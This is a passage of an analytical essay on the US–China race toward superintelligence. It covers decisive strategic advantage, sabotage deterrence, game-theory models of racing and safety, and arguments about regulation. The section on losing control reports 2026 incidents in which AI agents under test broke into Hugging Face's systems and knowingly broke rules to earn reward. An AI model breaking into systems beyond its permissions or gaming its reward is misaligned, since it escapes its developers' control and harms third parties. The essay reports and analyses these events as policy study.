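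Secrecy would be a better sign of the state's involvement. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its best laboratories give their models away. Alibaba already keeps Qwen3-Max private, so one company withholding a model means little, but an order to all of them to stop releasing models would be strong evidence. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. That is a small step toward secrecy, but any government might want to keep such tools from criminals.

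The clearest sign of a race would be Beijing concentrating its chips in one or two projects. It doesn't have enough to put AI into every factory and also train the world's largest models, so to race it would have to take chips away from ordinary users and competing companies, which would set back the AI Plus plan. Transformer's 2026 investigation found no concerted move of this kind. Washington's November restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models since then, and as chips become scarcer, Beijing will find it harder to avoid choosing between spreading AI through the economy and training the largest models.

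## What is the case for accelerating alone?

The case for accelerating doesn't need China to be racing towards superintelligence today. It only needs China to be able to take the lead if America slows down. American officials rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but together their statements amount to something like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. The first country to have it may be able to keep it.
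3. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one.
4. Limits on American developers slow down only America.
5. Therefore the United States is safer going as fast as it can.

Advocates can argue for speed even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the first country will dominate the rest. If a Chinese victory would be a disaster, speed looks like a sensible precaution, as long as it isn't dangerous in itself.

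### The advocates

Trump writes on the opening page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that new technologies such as AI could reshape the global balance of power, and that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying "Nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI", not even missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

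The administration's reason for thinking a lead would last is mostly commercial. According to its online summary of the *AI Action Plan*, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and get the economic and security benefits. An ecosystem is the chips, models and applications that customers build on, and customers are reluctant to switch because they would have to rebuild.

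Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a more dramatic version of this case. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), they predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They told Trump that he had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Amodei now wants a slower pace, but he still thinks the lead matters.

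He also gives the best argument that a Chinese lead would be worse. Besides the danger of Chinese military domination, the passage Bauschard quotes includes a warning that projects linked to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Republicans in Congress put the point in moral terms. Senator Jim Banks calls AI "a moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says America is the superhero and China the supervillain, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Banks's office.

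The claim that limits on AI slow only America has the most support in Washington. Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium the day after Amodei's September essay, because "China will overlap us", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later, he said AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

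Johnson had made the fullest case for speed in March, at a forum for technology executives and politicians. He said that America would win if government resisted "the siren song of control", and that the window for American leadership "will not stay open indefinitely", according to the Office of the Speaker (2026). He also told the executives how much they would gain from new tax breaks for research and investment. Fortune (2026) noticed that lawmakers and companies at the forum, though apparently united against China, disagreed about whether to keep the best American technology at home. Nvidia had just received permission to sell advanced chips to China.

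Politicians now use this argument so often that some of them worry it is overused. In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said that talk of winning the AI race with China was losing its impact, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Johnson may also soon lose influence, because the election result described in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* will probably cost him the speakership in January.

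### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term *decisive strategic advantage* into the AI debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant an advantage big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He argued that whether anyone gets one depends largely on how fast AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability. If this transition takes decades, several projects will probably stay close, but if it takes days, the leader may finish before anyone else has started.

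Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage". In a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he describes two ways a superintelligence could provide one. It could disable a rival's military command through cyberattacks, or it could keep improving itself until its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable.

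The second way makes a lead of a few months seem so important. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that AI will eventually help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether American dominance would last.

Suppose, for example, that the leading country takes six months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation then builds its successor in half the time. The leader finishes the first generation after six months, the second after nine, the third after ten and a half, and the fourth after just over 11. A rival on the same path but seven months behind would not have finished even its first by then. If every generation took six months instead, the rival would be only about one generation behind.

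But the rival still finishes its own fourth generation seven months after the leader did. Progress can't keep doubling in speed forever, and when it slows, the rival reaches the same level seven months after the leader. So faster progress makes the gap in capability much wider without making it last any longer. To gain lasting dominance, the leader has to use those seven months to stop the rival from catching up, and advocates of speed rarely explain how America would do that.

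### What would have to be true

A short lead would become dominance only if AI improved very quickly, rivals were slow to copy it, and the leading country could quickly turn software into physical power over other countries.

Nobody knows whether AI will improve that quickly, and Arbel and Tokson expect bottlenecks. Advocates can fairly reply that it would be reckless to bet national security on a bottleneck that might not exist.

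Copying has been fast so far. Dan Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, because they are behind "but not by years". Graylin argues that software and know-how are much harder to guard than the fissile material in a bomb. He points to reports that unauthorised people accessed Anthropic's Mythos model, and to tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at hacking. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI is also American. The best Chinese model that American government testers had tried by then did far worse than GPT-5.5 on their hacking exercises.

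Advocates have a better reply, which is that a laboratory in the middle of a rapid takeoff could keep its best models to itself. Chinese companies have caught up partly by studying and querying American models after their release. Without a release, they would have little to copy unless they stole the weights, and they would still need chips to run what they stole. Pottinger (2026) told Congress that China's shortage of advanced chips is the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States. If he is right, though, America's lead depends more on chips than on accelerating.

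The theory is probably weakest in explaining how software becomes physical force. Amodei worries about Chinese drones run by AI, but as Bauschard points out, somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the equipment to the war. A superintelligence could speed up all of that work, but China has more factories than the United States.

Cyberattacks need no factories, so they offer a shorter path. Mast says even a six-day lead would matter, because America's models could use it to find and plug security holes, while China could use the same lead to exploit American ones. He is right about the danger of being second, but organisations have too large a backlog of repairs to plug most of the holes in six days. His example supports helping defenders more than it supports seeking world domination.

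For the United States to dominate China through a cyberattack, the attack would have to stop China from retaliating, and China has nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines. Graylin thinks a lead in superintelligence would be of little use unless America were willing to use it, untested, in an all-out first strike. He says even a successful strike would bring a devastating response. An advocate of accelerating could answer that a true superintelligence might find and disable every Chinese weapon, and nobody can rule that out. But a president would have to trust that a new and barely tested system had found them all.

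### The White House's milder version

The administration's own argument about standards and customers doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a war. It holds, plausibly, that if the world builds on American technology, America will get money and influence for years, much as it did from software and the internet.

But it isn't a very good argument for racing at the frontier, because most customers don't need the smartest model. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, were Chinese. He says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as comparable American ones. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the whole market, and American companies still earn far more. Even so, if the aim is the largest ecosystem, cheap models and good open weights might do more for America than reaching the next level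 of capability two months sooner.

Dan Wang similarly would rather America tried to "win the AI future" than the AI race, which he says has no clear end point. He wants America to build more power, revive its manufacturing and get its companies and workers to use the technology. Without an end point, the country would have to bear the burdens of racing indefinitely. An advocate of racing might answer that a permanent contest is why the country must never fall behind, but most countries get through such contests by choosing a pace they can sustain.

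### The nuclear monopoly

The most common historical comparison is the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, helped by spies inside the American project. Graylin and Dan Wang both use this history to argue that a monopoly on advanced AI wouldn't last.

The events of those four years are even more damaging to the theory. While only America had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and Mao's forces won most of China. The American arsenal was small at first, and American leaders did not want to start another world war. A few prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own arsenal, but the US government decided against it. The monopoly would have brought dominance only if the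 United States had been willing to launch such an attack.

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, grants the advocates that it mattered who got the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, which would have gone very differently if Nazi Germany had. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. So he thinks the case for calling AI a race depends on whether AI will be a greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether America and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

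Advocates can also say that AI differs from atomic bombs in two ways. AI might improve itself, which bombs couldn't do. A government could also use AI in many small ways that never justify a nuclear response, whereas bombs were too destructive to use for anything short of a catastrophe. Both differences are real, but the second makes AI sound more like an ordinary advantage that adds up slowly, in which case a few months matter less.

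### Winning a limited war

Better technology often fails to win wars. The United States was far better equipped than the Taliban, yet it left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. Governments fight most wars with only part of their strength because the goal isn't worth everything they have. In such wars, the side that cares more can outlast a better-equipped opponent, and better AI doesn't make voters care more about a distant country.

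Unlike in Afghanistan, both sides in a war over Taiwan would have modern weapons, and faster targeting or better air defences could decide battles. But a war in 2027 would depend on the AI that soldiers already had, along with the number of missiles and ships. Armies take so long to approve and install new models that a laboratory's seven-month lead might make no difference in the fighting.

The advocates have a better argument about economic strength. America outlasted the Soviet Union partly because its economy could pay for weapons, allies and a comfortable life at home at the same time. If AI makes a country much richer, that wealth will help it in any long contest. This is a strong reason to develop AI and use it widely, but a much weaker reason to advance the frontier as fast as possible, because such growth comes over decades.

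### Attack before it is too late

A country that expects to be dominated has a reason to act first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead might make Chinese leaders feel they were running out of time, even if it made Americans feel safe.

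*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, turned this danger into a theory of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction." They argue that rivals will sabotage a state's project before it achieves superintelligence, because the state may dominate them if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it loses control.

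If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, rivals such as China could spy on the project and quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Large data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this threat already exists, and that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would invite such an attack. The paper still supports American AI development. It recommends that the United States make its own threats of sabotage credible, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in areas such as chipmaking and drones.

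MAIM is a serious objection to racing for dominance, but it would be an unreliable way to keep the peace. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody knows what signs a data centre would show a month before superintelligence. A government could attack too early because of a rumour, or too late because its rival had hidden its progress. Sabotage also only delays a project, and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

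There is some reason to think China would resist, though not necessarily by military force. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. He named China's control of rare earth minerals as one way to prevent it. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but Chinese officials can see that Trump has put "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in an official plan.

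Supporters of acceleration would answer that weakness also invites attack. If America slowed down and China pulled ahead, Washington would face the same temptation to strike. Bessent makes a more hopeful argument, that American strength makes China willing to negotiate. In June he attributed Beijing's willingness to discuss AI to America's lead, according to the article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished. By November he was promising that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may be right about what motivates Beijing. But a lead is useful in a negotiation only if the country that holds it is willing to trade some of it away, and Trump has been reluctant to accept limits that might end America's lead.

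### Do limits slow only America?

For some proposals, the answer is clearly yes. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had hired its full staff and written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain parts of the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

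Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, based on the comparison with Grok 4 in the previous section. An American company couldn't legally train such a model during the pause, but Alibaba could train its successor. The pause also has no fixed end date, because it lasts until the new department is ready. Johnson's objection applies fully to this proposal. Chinese companies might also slow down if they had less American progress to learn from, but it isn't safe to assume they would stop.

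Most proposed limits are much milder, and the advocates accept some of them. Johnson wants "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Less than two weeks later he signed one that asked companies to share their advanced models voluntarily before release, evidently because he thought this would not threaten that lead.

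So the argument works against a long, one-sided halt, but not against every rule. A two-week test shortens a company's lead by at most two weeks, and by less if the company keeps working during the test. Graylin adds that China regulates its AI industry heavily, and that sensible American rules needn't slow anyone down. He makes this sound too easy, because many Chinese rules concern political content and take up little research time. But China's rules do disprove the common claim that any regulation would give China the lead in AI.

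Trump's position has looked unusual at times. In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's praise for safety. Xi may only have been trying to make a good impression, since a country that is behind gives up little by praising safety.

### Who would control an American lead?

The claim that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one is reasonable but incomplete. Americans can vote out a government, sue it and criticise it in print, while Chinese citizens have little protection against theirs. But a company, not the country, would own an American superintelligence unless the government took it over.

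The public has few ways to control such a company. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models, and Congress is divided and inactive on AI regulation, as The Straits Times noted in September. The main new restraint is the voluntary accord that six large technology companies signed at the White House that month. If one of those companies built something that could disable another country's armed forces, the public would rely heavily on its executives' good intentions.

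Government control would bring its own danger, because a system strong enough to dominate China could also dominate Americans. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. A government with enough capable AI might not need them. Someone who trusts the current president with that much power also has to trust every later president, because they would inherit the system.

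Advocates can reply that if the United States slows down, the same power might end up with the Chinese government, which doesn't answer to voters. This is their best argument, and it would be decisive if the only choice were between a future American dictatorship and a Chinese one. But it gives Washington a reason to build democratic controls before it builds the system, and building those controls takes time.

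People might also lose control of the system. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. When Amodei discusses safety, he warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats AI as a tool that will do what its government wants. The contradiction isn't complete, since Amodei does mention alignment risks in Chinese projects. But the same problem affects the whole case for accelerating, because a faster and more powerful takeoff gives the first country a better chance of a decisive advantage while leaving less time to check whether the system is obedient. In the example above, the fourth generation would take less than a month to build, and neither country would have won if that system turned out to have goals of its own.

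Trump says critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". Amodei argues more carefully that American companies take alignment more seriously than Chinese ones. Chinese developers have published very little about testing for dangerous abilities, which is some evidence for his claim. That is a reason to want the careful companies in front, but companies that have to go as fast as possible will find it harder to stay careful.

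The signatories of the White House accord are still setting up basic checks. On 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to announce by then how they would monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

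## How could a race leave both countries worse off?

Two countries can each make a sensible choice and still end up worse off than if both had chosen differently. Many opponents of racing think the United States and China are heading for this outcome with AI. They often use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

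Suppose each country must either race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives America's payoff first and China's second. The numbers are illustrative. If both race, each gets 2, which already includes the risks of that race.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose we score each country's outcome, with higher scores being better. If China holds back, America gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because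 each side would gain by breaking it. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, thinks the two countries are already in this position with military AI.

But the table assumes that racing alone is safe. Suppose instead that it carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Racing alone is then worth only 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. America should still race if China does, but it should hold back if it is confident enough that China will too. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is the better choice when

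4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which works out as p > 2/3. America should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure of China's restraint.

This second game is a *stag hunt*, named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so it makes sense to go after the stag only if you trust the others to do the same. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) applies this story to AI.

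In this example, any risk above 20% turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is also stable, because 5 × 0.8 is 4. But with a risk of 25%, America would have to be about 89% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. Even when the risk is high, it remains stable for both countries to race, since neither wants to be the only one to stop.

### Which game are the countries playing?

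The general condition comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. Let A be the value of building AGI first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a country which holds back still beats one that races, and c the harm each country suffers if either of them races. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

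(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in something like a stag hunt if c is larger. For instance, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Racing then gains the country 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a harm of more than 2 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

In this model, the harm is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a race that has already started. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, the case for joining would be weaker. The RAND team accepts that changing the assumption of equal harm could change the game.

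Some people think AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that rules out restraint. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can build a bomb and not use it, but that making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, replies that fear of losing control of its own AI could hold a country back even without fear of retaliation. How high the risk of losing control must be depends on how bad the result would be. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the post calculates, 10% is enough.

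The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the real probability, and the outcome of the game depends on what each government believes it to be. RAND's model assumes that both make the same assessment. Suppose instead that China thinks the risk of racing alone is 40% and America thinks it is 5%. With the payoffs in the table, America would race whatever China did, so China would race too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks is very dangerous. Leaders' payoffs may also differ from their countries'. As a reader of the post pointed out, a leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

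In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for racing to superintelligence using its advocates' own assumptions. Advocates usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. But if both beliefs are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses, and the winner has to control an enormously powerful system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", much like the stag hunt, and that cooperation is the better strategy. Advocates can avoid this conclusion by expecting AI to be less powerful, but then they have less reason to hurry.

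Real governments also choose more than once. When Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose repeatedly, they found that the threat of future racing could keep both sides careful, provided that careful development brought large benefits in the meantime and AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round. The threat works better in the early years than in the last few months before AGI, because a country that expects AGI next month has little to fear from punishment the year after. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

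Babic and Wong think AI resembles a stag hunt for a different reason. They point out that one person's use of a model doesn't stop others from using it, and that both countries gain from trade. That is true of a chatbot, but a military advantage is valuable because the other side doesn't have it.

### Racing to the precipice

These games treat racing as a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety each competitor would give up.

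In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of ability and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

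The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

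More rivals increase the danger here because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. But extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than taking risks. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The effect of information is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up. A leader that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay in front. Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader is ahead by Δ, and its safety level is s. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. The two are equal when

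s = Δ / e

and the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1, it can take every precaution.

This means measuring a narrow lead more accurately could make a race more dangerous. But in a stag hunt, each side needs information about whether the other is holding back. Ideally, the two countries would learn a lot about each other's precautions and little about each other's abilities, but this would be hard to arrange because the same inspection could reveal both.

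The results depend heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that all safety work slows a team down. Some safety work does, such as testing a finished AI system for a month before using it. Other safety work makes a better product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. The model also leaves out the possibility that teams share safety research or that a government regulates them. Its percentages show how careful people could talk themselves into taking large risks, but they aren't forecasts.

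### Defeat and war

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues sorted the dangers of a race to superintelligence into three groups: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. The first is easy to overlook because people who call for a race usually assume they will win it. At most one country can win, and if the United States raced and provoked China into racing too, China could end up ahead.

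They give several reasons why a race could lead to war. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis, which could tempt a government to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances against this, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as "dead hand", and a weaker country falling behind might want something similar. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude they would win, especially if one had secretly hacked the other.

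Fear of a sudden shift in power could also lead to war. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that only feared losing its nuclear deterrent might still be quick to fire in a crisis. They acknowledge that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a government would have to be very frightened to attack a nuclear-armed country over its data centres. But they don't rule out such an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

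### When defence looks like attack

A security dilemma can start without either government wanting a war, because each side's defences frighten the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about the problem in 1978. It is worst when a country can't tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI often has both defensive and offensive uses. A model that finds flaws in software could help America repair its hospitals' computers or break into China's, and Chinese officials can't tell from the model's abilities which use America intends. If they respond by building a similar model, American officials face the same uncertainty, even if each side honestly describes its own programme as defensive.

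In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race makes this worse by encouraging policymakers to interpret even precautions as strategic moves. China has an interest in this argument because it casts American controls as part of the problem. But the argument applies to both countries, since a Chinese safety measure can look like a trick to an American who thinks everything is part of the race.

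Xiao also worries about accidents. An AI system might fail because of bad data or an unexpected interaction with another system, and the other country might mistake the failure for an attack. Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, an American AI agent in a badly contained test broke into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officers would see an intrusion from America. The Americans might not know about it yet, and if they called to explain, they would sound like they were lying. Capri adds that somebody could cause such an incident deliberately by tampering with a country's AI. Neither gives an example of a military crisis that began this way, so the warning is plausible but so far unproven.

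### Losing control, and the incidents of 2026

The remaining danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, misaligned AI, has no close parallel in earlier arms races. They think a race would leave less time and money for alignment, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy, which would keep the public from debating the risks. If developers disagreed about what is safe, the least cautious one would also decide for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

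They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who developed the sabotage theory described in the previous section. The three warn that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials in an AI race to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

AI systems have already escaped their developers' control for short periods. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of this incident by OpenAI and an outside group, as well as a UK AI Security Institute report on a security incident that month, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get reward. Reward is the score developers use in training to show a system what they want it to do, and capable systems often find unintended ways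 to earn it.

This explanation doesn't involve China or any other competitor, because a laboratory with no rivals could train an agent the same way and get the same behaviour. Competition might explain why companies gave such capable agents so much freedom before they had good enough barriers, but showing that would require evidence that staff skipped or shortened checks to save time. Rendall and colleagues offer no such evidence for these incidents and don't blame them on the race. It seems likely that competition made the incidents somewhat more probable, but the way companies train their models was the more direct cause.

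If competition did play a part, it may have been competition among American companies rather than with China. Capri thinks much of the arms race is driven by Silicon Valley, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others compete "at breakneck pace". Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, which supports this view. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little for safety if it left American companies just as eager to beat each other.

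A slower pace would give companies more time to build better barriers and to notice problems in training. It wouldn't by itself make them change how they reward their models.

### The race as an argument against regulation

A race can also reduce safety by discouraging governments from passing laws. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

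He gives several American examples. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. A month later, in its advice on the government's AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban said America would lose the AI race without it.

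Abiri thinks this argument rests on three false promises. One is that speed brings a lasting lead. He says the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages like these are a poor measure of the lead, but estimates in months also suggest that China catches up quickly. A law can protect people for decades, so giving it up for a lead of a few months is a bad trade unless those months are decisive.

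He is less convincing when he disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD instead of destroying the car industry. He cites a review of economic research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a rule that forbids training a model until it passes a test can delay a company by weeks, unlike an exhaust standard, which specifies what the company must build. Some AI rules would slow development, and it is better to admit this and ask whether the delay is worth it.

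Abiri's best argument is against the claim that deregulation makes a country safer. Many of the rules he defends have little effect on how fast a company can train a model. For example, rules can require laboratories to check synthetic DNA orders for attempts to assemble a dangerous virus, or websites to label AI-generated video. Dropping these rules would hardly speed America up against China, and it would make it easier for China, or anyone else, to harm Americans.

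His title suggests that each country's deregulation drives the other's. The claim is well documented for the United States but weaker for China, because Beijing has kept passing rules for its AI companies.

### Can rivalry make AI safer?

Advocates of competition can reply that governments and investors spend more on AI when they fear losing, and that some of that money pays for testing, security and alignment research. Competitors also have selfish reasons to be careful. Militaries want drones that follow orders, and Abraham and colleagues note that even minor accidents could cause a public backlash and stall a country's progress.

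According to Capri, Palantir's head, Alex Karp, takes AI safety to mean that America and its allies win. Karp's company makes money from the rivalry, but Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more carefully for the same policy in 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. The model in "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports him, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution.

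Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable damage. America would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Some American companies have been more willing, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they have slowed down this year. But a government that believes every month counts is unlikely to give up many months for safety, and more funding can't fully make up for lost time when researchers need months to study a new system.

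The argument about deterrence is stronger. In the table at the start of this section, the worst result for either country is to hold back while the other races. A country that can defend itself has less to fear from that result, and a government that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), includes opposing views on whether this is a reason for speed. Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. There is some logic to Kreps's view, because good AI advisers might correct the misjudgements that start wars, but leaders would first have to survive the race and then trust the advice.

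America can also deter attacks without trying to be first to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the systems around AI more resilient and learning to counter rivals' military AI, whatever the pace of progress. Their strategy doesn't involve trying to win the race or slow it. This seems a better way to deter an attack on Taiwan than developing the next model two months early, because armies fight with the systems they already have.

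Rivals can even help each other with safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment research in the same way, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But alignment research is much harder to share than a device that only locks a weapon, because a method for making AI obey its owner would also make a hostile army's AI more reliable.

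## Do chip controls and measures against copying preserve the American lead?

The United States restricts the chips that China can use, and American AI companies try to stop Chinese ones from copying their models. Both measures have probably lengthened the American lead, but by months rather than years, and the chip controls will matter less once China can make enough good chips itself.

### What the rules restrict

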